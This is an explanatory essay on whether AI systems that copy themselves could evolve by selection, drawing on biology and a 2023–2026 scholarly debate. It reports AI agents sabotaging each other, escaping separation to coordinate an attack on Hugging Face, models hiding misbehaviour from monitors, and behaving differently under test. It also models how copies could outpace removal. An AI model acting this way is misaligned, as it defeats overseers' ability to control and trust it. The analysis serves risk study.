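Neither kind of hardware can speed up feedback from the outside world. A company can test a thousand robot arms side by side, but each arm still needs a few seconds to pick up a cup. If customers renew their subscriptions monthly, a program that annoys them loses no income until their next renewal, up to 2.6 billion milliseconds later.

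Replicators could multiply without waiting for the feedback. Selection would then act on traits that affect their numbers sooner, such as copying speed or the ability to overwrite a neighbour. The programs might evolve quickly, but they wouldn't become better at serving customers.

### How long an improvement takes to spread

A single generation is also a very small amount of evolution. Suppose one program in a population of a million acquires a mutation that gives it 1 per cent more offspring than the others. Write N for the population size and s for the advantage, here 0.01. The ratio of mutants to the rest starts at about 1/N and grows by a factor of 1 + s per generation. When only one program without the mutation is left, the ratio is about N. It has therefore grown by a factor of N², which takes

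t = ln(N²)/ln(1 + s) ≈ 2 ln(N)/s

generations, or about 2,800 in this case. At a millisecond each, the mutation takes over in 3 seconds. At the 54 minutes of the Palisade chain it needs about 100 days, and at the taught child's two days it needs 15 years.

This assumes that the mutation survives its first few generations, when chance can eliminate it. In standard models, a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage has about a 2 per cent chance of surviving, so on average about 50 such mutations have to arise before one takes over. Mutations with larger advantages spread much faster. One that doubles the number of offspring takes over in 40 generations, or 80 days at two days per generation.

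### Tens of thousands of generations of bacteria

The longest-running evolution experiment with bacteria gives an idea of how many generations a major new trait can take to evolve. Richard Lenski, one of the researchers behind the Avida study, started it in 1988 with twelve populations of *Escherichia coli*. Each day, his group moves one per cent of every population into a flask of fresh food, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold over between six and seven generations.

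The flasks contain glucose, which the bacteria eat, and citrate, which this species normally can't take up when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, or 13 years' worth of daily transfers, one population evolved the ability to use the citrate. None of the other eleven had done so by 70,000 generations. All twelve kept adapting to their flasks in smaller ways, though more slowly over time.

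At a millisecond per generation, 31,500 generations would take only 32 seconds. But each flask produces roughly 500 million new bacteria a day, so the successful population had gone through more than two trillion births. A single processor running that many programs one after another, for a millisecond each, would take about 75 years. A million processors could do it in 40 minutes, as long as a millisecond was enough to test each program.

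The ability to use citrate also depended on earlier changes. In 2008, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported that they had restarted evolution from frozen samples of the population that had evolved it. Some of the later samples evolved citrate use again, but they found no citrate users among more than 8 trillion cells of the original ancestor.

Another research group later grew *E. coli* with citrate as the main food, and the first citrate users appeared within as few as 12 generations. In Lenski's flasks, glucose met the bacteria's needs for much of their growth, so using citrate initially brought less benefit. The environment can change the waiting time more than a thousandfold, so the number of generations alone is a poor guide to what a population will evolve.

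### How much selection can add per generation

Several researchers have tried to calculate a general speed limit, measured in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives a simple version of the argument. If two parents have 16 children and only two can survive, selection eliminates seven-eighths of the possibilities, which provides at most three bits of information.

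The argument comes from a 1995 paper by Robert Worden, which Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends against its critics. He measures information in the traits of a whole species. If half the population has blue eyes and half brown, and later everyone has blue eyes, the species has gained one bit. With n offspring per pair, the long-term gain is less than about

log₂(n/2) bits per generation

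and all the species' traits have to share it. *No Speed Limit For Evolution* objects that this is no fixed limit, because some organisms have enormous numbers of offspring. That is true, but the logarithm grows slowly. With two million offspring per pair, the limit is still only 20 bits.

The physicist David MacKay got a very different result in 1999. In his model, a genome has G bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation and then loses its less fit half. With mutation alone, the population gains up to about one bit per generation, much as Worden would expect. With sexual reproduction, it gains on the order of √G bits, because mixing the parents' genomes keeps producing new differences for selection to act on. For a genome of 100 million bits, that is on the order of 10,000 bits per generation.

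Worden calls MacKay's method of adding up good bits absurd, because an organ or a chain of chemical reactions needs all of its parts, and one bad part can make the good ones worthless. This objection is strong for program code, where a single wrong letter can break the program, but weaker for traits that many genes each affect a little.

Researchers disagree partly about what to count. The geneticist Motoo Kimura, who made an early calculation of this kind, held that selection creates log₂(1/p) bits when a type with starting frequency p takes over. By this measure, the mutation that spread through a million programs counts as 20 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per generation. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) objects that this measure grows without limit as p shrinks. The same mutation would count as 30 bits in a population of a billion, even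 though it would change each program by the same amount.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, avoid this problem by comparing a population under selection with the same population evolving by mutation and luck alone. The more the likely outcomes differ, the more information selection has added. If V is the variance in relative fitness, they prove that an asexual population of size N gains at most

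N × V/ln 2 bits per generation

For 100 programs whose fitness typically varies by 10 per cent (V = 0.01), the limit is 1.4 bits. For a million such programs it is 14,000 bits, so there is no universal limit of about one bit. Populations usually stay well below the limit, and weak selection on many parts of the genome at once comes closest to it. Strong selection produces far less from the same variation in fitness, which is why Kimura and Worden, whose calculations left out chance, arrived at stricter limits.

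For AI systems that copy themselves whole, MacKay's figure for mutation alone is probably the best rough guide. If each generation added one bit and took one millisecond, selection could in principle determine all 36 billion bits of a 4.5-gigabyte weights file in about 14 months. At two days per generation, it would take around 200 million years. Both estimates are optimistic because they assume that every generation adds a full bit and that no bits are later lost.

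Gradient training, the standard way to train neural networks, improves a model much more per test than random changes do. It calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, then adjusts all the weights at once to reduce the error. This takes about three times as much computation as running the model. In a model with 0.6 billion weights, a random change of the same size typically has about 1/24,000 of the effect, and half the time it makes the model worse.

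The gap is smaller when a model already has most of the abilities it needs, so evolution strategies could improve large models with only 30 noisy copies per step. Selection can also use results that gradient training can't use directly, such as a model leaving two working copies on other machines, because gradient training needs an error that it can trace back through the calculation to each weight.

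### Designed changes and simulated tests

The best reply to these limits is that they apply only to information that selection supplies. *No Speed Limit For Evolution* makes this point against Worden, who apparently ignores cultural inheritance and genetic engineering. If an agent copies a working routine of 10,000 bytes from another program, its genome gains up to 80,000 bits in one generation, and no competitor has to die. An agent that designs a good change itself can gain similar amounts of information as quickly.

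This is correct, and the strongest reason to think AI systems could change much faster than organisms do. But the time then goes into writing and checking the changes. A routine of 10,000 bytes is roughly 3,000 tokens, which take half a minute to generate at 100 tokens a second. The agent also has to test the routine, since nearly half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's children could no longer edit code.

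Zhang and colleagues saved time by running the full set of tests on only the most promising children, but the system still took about four hours per agent. A better language model might need fewer attempts, and faster chips would shorten each one, but neither is likely to cut four hours to a millisecond.

A simulation can run faster than the real world. The Kempner simulation, for example, took about 18 milliseconds per time step for its whole population. But an agent needs many steps to find food and reproduce, so even these small networks had generations much longer than a millisecond. Evolution in a simulation also favors whatever succeeds there, even if it would fail in the real world. Ofria's digital organisms adapted to his test environment, and a robot controller might similarly come to depend on the simulator's inaccurate friction.

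### What could evolve in milliseconds

Evolution in milliseconds is possible if the replicator is tiny and the test is a short calculation, as in the block game. To score a controller, the computer plays 80 trials of 20 time steps and looks up one entry in a table of 64 letters at each step. Hintze's lineage tried 20 tables per generation, or 32,000 look-ups. If each look-up takes 10 nanoseconds, a generation without the language model takes about a third of a millisecond.

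Hintze ran 30 simulated lineages in which an ordinary program mutated the table. They typically reached a score of 95 per cent after about 65 generations, which would take 21 milliseconds at this speed. The lineage with a language model needed over half an hour to reach a similar score.

Other small programs could evolve at a similar pace, for example to sort short lists or compress short texts. Programs that copy themselves within one computer's memory could also evolve in milliseconds, but selection would favour much the same traits as in Tierra, such as quick copying and resistance to parasites.

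Evolution with generations of a few milliseconds could not favour skill at running a business or winning someone's trust, because nothing that happens in that time depends on such skills. Recorded data can only partly replace slow feedback. A computer can test a simple rule for trading shares on ten years of daily prices in well under a millisecond. A population of such rules would soon fit those ten years very well, including the chance movements in price, but finding out which rules work would still require waiting for tomorrow's prices.

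## What would make many programs one super-organism

A million programs that evolve in milliseconds are still separate competitors. For over a century, beginning with ants, biologists have studied what can turn many individuals into one.

In 1911 the entomologist William Morton Wheeler argued that an ant colony is literally an organism, because it feeds and defends itself as a whole and produces new colonies. He compared the queen to a body's egg cells and the workers to the rest of the body. Biologists came to call such a colony a superorganism. The idea lost favour in the 1960s, when most biologists began to explain traits by their benefit to individuals or genes instead of groups. The biologist David Sloan Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober revived it in 1989. In their account, a group is a superorganism if selection acts on it as a whole and its members don't compete with one another.

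A group that acts together is a superorganism only if it also leaves offspring groups that resemble it. Honeybee colonies do this, because each new colony descends from the queen of an old one. The members of a superorganism normally divide the labour, including reproduction, so most never have offspring. Something also has to suppress competition inside the group, or the members that take the most for themselves will replace the others.

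### From single cells to bodies

In their 1995 book, John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry included the formation of animal colonies, such as those of insects, among the major transitions in evolution. In earlier transitions, separate genes joined into chromosomes, two kinds of microbe merged into the complex cells of animals and plants, and single cells formed bodies. In each transition, units that had reproduced alone became able to reproduce only as parts of something larger.

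Their list also includes new ways of storing and passing on information, such as human language. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, separates these from "transitions in individuality", which must also produce a new, larger unit of selection. By this standard, a network of AI agents that had only found a better way to share information would not be a super-organism.

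The step from cells to bodies is hard to explain because selection can improve the way bodies reproduce only if they already reproduce and pass on their traits, and a loose clump of cells does neither. Rainey proposes that the surroundings can at first give clumps these abilities, which he calls ecological scaffolding. He imagines a pond with enough oxygen only at the surface, and reeds standing well apart. A cell settles on a reed, and its descendants form a mat around the stem. Eventually the mat becomes too heavy and sinks, and a cell from another mat founds a new one on the empty reed. The gaps between the reeds keep the mats separate, the travelling cells let mats produce offspring, and each new mat resembles its parent because it starts from one cell.

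Selection now acts on mats as well as on cells. The fastest-dividing cells outcompete the others inside a mat, but if their mat sinks early, it has less time to send out founders. Cells that grow more slowly and make more glue may do better in the long run. Cells may eventually evolve to run the cycle without the reeds. Laboratory populations of microbes have evolved life cycles in which mat-forming cells alternate with cells that disperse.

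The conflict between the two levels never fully disappears. Cancer begins when mutations free a cell from the body's limits on division, and its descendants multiply, harming the body. The tumour usually dies with its host, but *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes tumours in dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish whose cells pass from one animal to another and have become long-lived lineages of their own.

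### Selection between groups and within them

The Price equation can keep accounts for both levels at once. Treat each group as one type, and write W for the average number of offspring per member of a group and Z for the group's share of cooperative programs. The transmission term then contains the change in that share inside each group. Applying the equation again to the members of one group turns this change into a covariance too. If the groups are equally large and copying is exact, the result is

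w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E(Cov_group(w, z))

The first term, selection between groups, is positive if groups with more cooperators have more offspring per member. The second term, selection within groups, is the covariance of fitness and cooperation inside each group, averaged over all groups.

Suppose cooperators maintain a shared tool that helps every program in the group copy itself, while cheaters only use it. In a group with a share p of cooperators, each cheater leaves 1 + 5p offspring. A cooperator leaves 5p, because maintaining the tool costs it one offspring. Two groups of ten then develop like this:

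| | Group A | Group B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators and cheaters at the start | 8 and 2 | 2 and 8 | 10 and 10 |
| Offspring per cooperator and per cheater | 4 and 5 | 1 and 2 | |
| Cooperators and cheaters in the next generation | 32 and 10 | 2 and 16 | 34 and 26 |
| Share of cooperators, before and after | 80%, 76% | 20%, 11% | 50%, 57% |

The cooperators' share falls within both groups but rises overall, because group A produces 42 programs and group B only 18. In the equation, selection between groups contributes 0.36 and selection within them −0.16. The sum, 0.20, divided by the mean fitness of 3 gives the rise of 6.7 percentage points.

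Mixing the programs reverses the result. If each group had five cooperators and five cheaters, neither group would outgrow the other, and the cooperators' share would fall from 50 to 42 per cent.

The cooperators' gain also reverses over time if the original groups keep growing by the same rules and never split into new ones. The cooperators' overall share peaks at 64 per cent in the third generation and drops below half in the sixth. By then almost every program descends from group A, so hardly any selection between groups remains, while cheaters keep spreading within group A.

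Groups can avoid this by starting from very few members. If each group grows from a single program, every group consists entirely of cooperators or entirely of cheaters. Cooperators leave five offspring each and cheaters one, so if half the founders cooperate, the cooperators' share rises from 50 to 83 per cent in the next generation. Most animals start from one fertilised egg, which has the same effect on their cells.

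Rainey reports an experiment in which selection between groups overcame selection within them. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of two strains of bacteria, identical except that one glowed red and the other green. Every 48 hours they discarded 30 of these communities and used each of the other 30 to start two new ones, with about 100 cells each. When they chose the survivors at random, green had taken over after 35 rounds, because green cells grew faster. When they kept the communities closest to an equal mixture, both strains survived.

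The experiment shows how strong selection between groups can be, but the researchers chose the winners and moved the cells themselves, so they were breeding whole communities of bacteria. Rainey expects further selection to produce interactions between the strains that keep the mixture stable without outside help. Computer models support this, but the bacteria had not reached that stage.

### Mutual policing

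Groups can also restrain their members directly. Honeybee workers can lay eggs, but other workers find and eat most of them. In 1995 Frank published a model of how such mutual policing could spread.

In the model, each member puts some effort z, between 0 and 1, into grabbing a larger share of the group's resources. The grabbing itself wastes resources, so a member's fitness is

(z/z̄) × (1 − z̄)

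where z̄ is the group's average effort. The first factor rewards members who grab more than the others, and the second shrinks as the whole group grabs more. Selection settles at z̄ = 1 − r. Here r is relatedness, which measures how much more alike the members of a group are than random members of the population. In a group of exact copies r is 1, and nobody grabs anything. If r is 1/4, the members waste three-quarters of what the group has.

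Frank then let members put resources into policing, which makes the group divide some of its resources equally no matter who grabs. If r is above zero, policing starts to spread when complete policing would use up less than a fraction 1 − r of a member's share. If r is 1/4 and complete policing uses up a tenth of the share, selection leads to complete policing, and average fitness rises from 0.25 to 0.9. Exact copies don't need policing because they have no conflict to suppress.

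### Copies of a program as the cells of a body

Exact copies of a program inherit the same information, just as the cells of a body share the same genes apart from new mutations. If one copy gives up its own offspring so that another can have more, the next generation still inherits the same information. Selection therefore favours cooperation among the copies until variants arise. Error-checked copying keeps the weights identical, but agents can also inherit notes and prompts, and a changed prompt might lead one agent to copy itself at the expense of the rest.

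In Tierra, cheaters moved in between programs that needed their neighbours to reproduce. Nothing kept the cheaters out, and the clusters of neighbours didn't reproduce as units, so selection couldn't favour clusters without cheaters.

Engineers could prevent this. One master file could hold the weights, prompts and roles for an entire group. A program could start every member from that file and regularly check that nothing had changed. New variants would enter only through the master file, so groups would differ, but the members of each group would share the same heredity. The checks would police the group using very few resources. None of the systems in the replication tests worked this way. In Zhou and Freeman's test, GLM-5.2 and the Llama models it installed looked a little like a queen with sterile workers, but no new queen appeared.

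A software group has weaker boundaries than a body. Few cells can survive outside their own body, but a program can run on any suitable machine it can reach. A cheater that ruined its own group could move to another, as transmissible tumours do, and so escape the selection between groups that would otherwise eliminate it.

A super-organism would also reproduce more slowly than its members. Growing from one program to about a thousand requires ten doublings, which would take nine hours at the Palisade chain's 54 minutes per copy. Cheaters that arose early would have up to ten generations to spread inside the group before selection between groups acted once. Shortening the members' generation time wouldn't remove this advantage, because the group would still need ten doublings.

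### Cooperation and conflict among agents in 2026

Division of labour seems to be the easiest requirement for AI agents to meet. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents with identical instructions and a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw, but this didn't make them clearly more efficient. In the parts of the code that agents working separately had also searched, the group found about as many flaws as those agents did for the same amount of generated text.

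Agents had more trouble when their work overlapped. Anthropic also asked groups of agents to build a computer game together. Agents based on two older models often made conflicting changes, most of which never became part of the shared code. Agents based on two newer models avoided conflicts mainly by working on separate files. Only agents based on the latest model, Sonnet 5, worked extensively on shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

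Copies of one model can also work against each other. When Anthropic gave three copies incompatible instructions for the same software, without telling them about one another, they sabotaged each other's work and some locked the others out. The outcome depended on the model, and 98 per cent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

The conflict between these copies is consistent with Frank's result, even though they had identical weights. In his model, relatedness leads to cooperation because cooperative groups of relatives leave more offspring, so their traits spread over many generations. Nothing had selected these agents for the success of their group. Their behaviour came from training and from their conflicting instructions. The agents that won gained control of some software, and some wrote self-copying programs to defend it, but neither the agents nor the group of three left offspring.

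AI agents cooperated on a much larger scale in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the attack for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Some assigned tasks, and others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

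This self-sacrifice resembles that of worker bees, but it has a different cause. A worker that dies for her colony helps the queen produce more bees with similar genes, so selection can preserve the behaviour. The agents had no queen or descendants. According to Wijk and colleagues, they joined the attack because they thought it would be useful to the others and were generally inclined to help their peers. The group had division of labour and some ways of settling disputes, but it didn't reproduce. OpenAI had started every agent, and the agents never founded a second group.

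### People and AI as one individual

The new individual might be a partnership between AI and people rather than a group of agents. Rainey argues that such partnerships could form quite easily. Suppose a law required everyone to carry an AI device and to copy its contents to a new device for each child. People already differ and have children who resemble them. The devices would also differ, because each had adapted to its owner, and copying would pass those differences on. If some pairs of person and device left more children than others, selection would act on the pairs.

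The law would play the same role as the reeds in the pond. Rainey expects selection on the pairs to make each partner more dependent on the other, until the pairs no longer need the law. He bases this on the origin of complex cells, in which once-independent microbes became mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. He also worries that a state or a religious group could tamper with what the devices pass on.

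Rainey considers the objection that an AI device is just another tool. Hammers also affect their owners' survival, and people improve them over time and pass them on to their children. He replies that AI can learn from its owner and respond immediately, so the two can adapt to each other much faster. This difference explains why people might come to depend on AI, but not why a family's device would keep its inherited differences.

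Updates are likely to erase many of those differences. Rainey notes that people and their gut microbes would evolve as one unit if children got the microbes only from their mothers and picked up no others later. AI devices are far from meeting this condition, because developers send the same new models to millions of families. A child might inherit a parent's settings and stored conversations, but the model that uses them would come from the developer.

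His 2026 paper takes account of part of this problem. It describes today's language models as showing "persistence without descent", because developers retrain and update them but the models don't reproduce, so people and models don't form pairs that reproduce. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* discusses two other possibilities: AI systems that reproduce independently and later become partners with humans, and AI that children inherit from their parents. Rainey calls this analysis speculative.

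The paper's most relevant example for the super-organism claim is a company. Companies differ and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. Rainey suggests this could change if AI systems held a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions. Someone could then copy the systems to a new place, where the systems would recruit people and form a similar company. People who went along with the systems' decisions would be more likely to keep their jobs. Rainey warns that humans might end up subordinate, as mitochondria did after losing most of their genes.

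This comes closer to a super-organism than the agents in the attack on Hugging Face did, because the company as a whole would have offspring. Selection between such companies would still require the copies to keep their differences. If they all bought the same new model every few months, they would have the same problem as the family devices. Members would also have to put the company's growth ahead of their own, and an agent able to copy itself to a competitor could avoid doing so.

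Even a complete transition wouldn't necessarily produce one mind. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) asks what further organisation a combination of human and AI would need to be a single thinking individual. An ant colony passes the evolutionary tests, but that doesn't settle whether it is one mind.

None of these partnerships would reproduce in milliseconds. A person and a device would reproduce only when the person had children, and a human generation of 25 years lasts nearly 800 billion milliseconds. A company could found another company sooner, but it would first have to earn enough to pay for the new company's people and computers.

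## The dispute over what selection among AI systems would favour

Since 2023, biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued about whether AI systems are more likely to resemble the parasites that evolved by natural selection in Tierra, a simulation of self-copying programs, or spaniels, which people bred. Much of the argument is about who decides which systems get copied.

### Hendrycks's argument

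Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, set the terms of the current debate. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition between companies and between countries weakens safety measures.
2. Evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
3. So the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, in the sense that they have no motivation to cooperate with people.

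He supports the first premise with Lewontin's conditions, which he takes AI systems to meet because there are many of them, they differ in how successful they are, and developers carry some of their features over into later systems. If some developers build AIs that care about people, he expects less scrupulous systems from other developers to outcompete them. He supports the second premise by arguing that the usual sources of altruism in nature, such as kinship and the exchange of favours, may fail between people and AI.

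*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, uses "selfish" broadly to describe traits that expand AIs' influence at people's expense. One of its examples is an AI that helps people develop more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand. Such an AI can be selfish in this sense without any concern for itself, and its users may be delighted with it.

Hendrycks's most concrete example compares an agent that never breaks the law with one that only avoids getting caught. He expects the second to do better because it has more options. Whether it does depends on how often people detect violations and how many copies the offender then loses. Suppose breaking the law brings a lineage 5 per cent more copies per generation, but people delete every copy they catch doing it. If they catch 1 per cent of the copies, the lineage spreads, growing each generation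 by a factor of 1.05 × 0.99, or about 1.04, relative to its law-abiding rivals. If they catch 5 per cent, the factor is 0.9975 and the lineage slowly disappears.

### The reply from domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but reject the conclusion, because they think "natural selection" means different things in the two premises. The first premise is plausible if the term covers any process that meets the conditions, including breeding. The second is true only of blind selection, in which nobody chooses. People have bred many kinds of dog to be gentle and obedient, for example, and a dog that attacks people usually has no more puppies.

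According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. They agree with him about its theoretical importance, but point out that the difference matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread.

Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by this standard today's AI systems qualify. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, they would "go feral", and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be very dangerous. They also warn that domesticated AI systems could be dangerous, since an army could breed them to kill, just as some people have bred dogs to fight.

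Some of their other points are less reassuring. They note that AI developers borrow from one another, which mixes the lines of descent, and often make large changes instead of small ones. Both practices make AI evolution unlike that of animals, but borrowing also lets a successful trait spread faster, whether or not the trait is good for people.

Hendrycks could answer that competition forces companies to choose badly. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power became safer while companies competed. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Aviation is a good comparison for AI failures that are as visible as a plane crash and as easy to blame on one company, but not for a chatbot that flatters its users, because they may never notice the harm and may even prefer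 that chatbot. Whether markets select for safety therefore depends on whether customers can recognise a harmful trait and want to avoid it, which may vary by trait.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, *Evolvable AI*, a paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS), warned about AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels is an AI researcher, and Szathmáry wrote the 1995 book on major transitions in evolution with Maynard Smith.

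Müller and his colleagues distinguish two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment without anyone setting it up, as it did in Tierra. This resembles the difference between domestication and going feral, but they are more worried about both scenarios than the comparison suggests.

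*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that AI systems could inherit what their parents learned and design improvements instead of waiting for lucky mutations. It says they could become dangerous before they match human intelligence, since the rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals without any intelligence. A successful replicator would also compete with people for resources. The researchers conclude that people must keep "absolute and complete" central control over AI reproduction.

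Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares the first of these advantages with the way bacteria acquire resistance genes from other species. A language model might identify an ability it needs and find the code for it online. The article expresses more doubt that a major transition has begun. AI systems are growing larger and working in teams, but changes like these also happen in ordinary evolution.

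In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (May 2026), Boudry disputes how close the ecosystem scenario is. Müller and his colleagues had described the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards it. Boudry correctly objects that the system is still a case of breeding, because people chose the coding tests.

### Breeding for intelligence

The strongest point against the domestication analogy comes from Müller and his colleagues, whom Boudry quotes as saying that AI developers select for cognitive capacity and so close "the very gap that enables human control". Farmers never did this, since breeding a cow to give more milk does not make it better at escaping.

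Boudry answers with the example of chess computers, which people have selected for playing strength for decades. They are far better than any grandmaster but no harder to control. He thinks a drive for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. *Instrumental succession* similarly argues that much speculation about AI wrongly assumes it will behave like an evolved organism.

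This exchange mixes up ability and inclination. A stronger chess program can still only choose moves, so its record is little evidence about agents that can run commands and rent computers. For such agents, the ability to escape control clearly grows with general skill. The improvement between Claude models in the Palisade test is an example, but it isn't evidence of inclination, because the agents were told to copy themselves.

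The HUN-REN release claims that selection for intelligence will increase both AI systems' ability to escape and the probability that they will. To test the claim about probability, researchers would need to give weaker and stronger models the same opportunities to evade control, without asking them to, and compare how often they try. Boudry's comparison of AI to cows holds up if stronger models try less often because developers also select for obedience, but not if they try as often or more.

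In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry added in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of AI can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Boudry replied in *What Does AI Want?* that farmers bred successfully for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He and Friederich had already conceded that such breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous.

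The scale of use makes the problem worse for AI. If a model fails disastrously in one task out of 100,000, a test with 10,000 tasks has a 90 per cent chance of missing the failure, but ten million tasks in ordinary use would produce about a hundred disasters. An AI system might also behave differently under test, as Ofria's digital organisms evolved to do, whereas a poisonous potato variety is still poisonous when a breeder tests it.

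### Selection by customers, platforms and criminals

Müller and his colleagues also doubt that AI has anything like a single breeder. Once a company publishes a model's weights, thousands of people can copy and change the model. The company may select for obedience, but a social media platform may select for whatever keeps people online, and criminals for whatever gets past a filter. Companies in a hurry may put an early release ahead of a safe one.

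Boudry replies that domestication usually had many breeders. Thousands of farmers shaped medieval crops without a common plan, and dog owners bred for very different purposes. He thinks this variety makes it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one selfish type. If criminals breed AI systems for fraud, or companies breed them to be addictive, the harm comes from human intentions, as it does with cigarettes.

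That is a fair description of the cause, and it affects the remedy. Laws against fraud or addictive products can change what human breeders want, but fines can't deter a feral replicator. The distinction matters less to the people harmed. Variety also protects against convergence only if the breeders want different things, and users who otherwise disagree may all prefer an agent that refuses fewer requests.

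Researchers could check this in the same way as for licences on Hugging Face. They would take models that differ in how often they flatter, deceive or ignore restrictions but are otherwise similar, and compare how many users and descendants each has a year later. Boudry cites the analyst Will Rinehart's claim that competition has pushed companies towards better alignment, which is based on newer models scoring higher on alignment tests. Those scores don't show whether customers reward the improvement, or whether the models behave as well outside the tests.

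### Deception without a motive

Müller and his colleagues argue that deception gives an AI leverage over people, whether it evolved or came from training. Boudry thinks they misuse the word "deception". A moth with false eyes on its wings deceives birds in the biological sense because moths that fooled birds left more offspring. A language model trained on human writing produces deceptive text where a human character would deceive, just as it produces declarations of love in a romance. He thinks the model's future does not depend on whether the deception works.

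This may be true of a single conversation, but not of training, which keeps changes that score well and discards others. Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler's remark that selection in AI development acts on parameters and training procedures, not on whole systems trying to survive. But parameters are heritable, and those that remain have passed the tests. If concealment helps a model pass, training can favour it even though the model has no interest in surviving.

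Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that when developers penalised misbehaviour visible in a model's written reasoning, strong training pressure led the model to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites this result as evidence that control can favour the appearance of good behaviour.

Boudry and Friederich set a higher bar for a Darwinian explanation. Deception would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect this. Boudry adds that when companies find deceptive behaviour, they train it out of later models. This works only for the deception they find, so we would need to know how much current tests miss. A company can estimate that by training models to have known hidden faults and checking how many its own testers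 discover.

### Would imperfect control breed resistance?

Müller and his colleagues expect any attempt to control evolving AI to favour the systems that resist it, unless the control is perfect, just as antibiotics kill ordinary bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Boudry agrees that feral AI would be hard to eliminate, but expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won.

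Defenders don't always need perfect control, though. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent are loose, each starts two more, and defenders remove 90 per cent of the new copies before they can reproduce. Each copy then leaves 0.2 successors on average, so the population dies out after making about 2,500 new copies. A variant that escapes removal 60 per cent of the time would leave 1.2 successors and could spread. If one new copy in a million is such a variant, the chance that any appear is only 0.25 per cent. If one in a thousand is, we should expect two or three.

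The danger therefore depends on how many copies there are and how often they produce a heritable way to evade removal. Smallpox died out even though vaccination never reached everyone. Exact copies, like those in the Palisade test, produce no heritable variants, so defenders who can remove one can probably remove the rest by the same method. Copies of an agent that can plan are harder to remove, because each might invent a new way to evade removal and pass it on in its notes.

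In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite the Palisade test as evidence that AI systems can already copy themselves without authorisation. That overstates the result, since the agents were following instructions. Müller and colleagues do say that such copying isn't yet a result of evolution but would allow evolution to begin.

The two sides also disagree about a comparison with COVID-19. In a Dutch-language press release, KVAB (2026), the Royal Flemish Academy of Belgium, warns of a "Wuhan moment" in which AI agents endanger the world before anyone can stop them. Boudry objects that the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, while people have controlled AI reproduction from the start. Müller and his colleagues answer that they meant that people knew the routes by which new diseases reach humans and could have regulated them more strictly. The two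 sides therefore don't disagree about the biology. Current AI systems lack the virus's long history of selection for spreading, and it is uncertain how much of that history deliberate design could replace.

### How much control, and at what cost

Müller and his colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that precaution can do harm too, and blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. But the principle already mentions cost-effectiveness, so the disagreement should be about whether each measure is cost-effective.

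Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which would impose little burden because hardly anyone has a legitimate use for one. Complete central control over AI reproduction would go much further, because taken literally it would have to cover every private computer that holds a downloadable model.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a middle position. They want regulators to check whether a system can start new copies, whether its prompts, memories or tools persist, and whether it can change them. Regulators would also check for pressures that favour some variants, such as market success or evasion, and for access to resources such as cloud computers. Developers of powerful agents would have to keep records of descent for their prompts, tools and model versions. These records would show which variants had the most descendants,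 which is much of the data this debate lacks.

### Crops, pests, viruses and firms

An analogy can show that a process is possible and suggest which conditions to look for. It can't tell us how fast or how likely the process would be in a different system. How well it works depends on whether the two cases share the conditions that produced the result:

| Analogy | AI systems it fits best | Where it fails |
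|---|---|---|
| Crops and dogs | Models that companies train, test and release | People didn't select crops or dogs for the skills needed to escape control |
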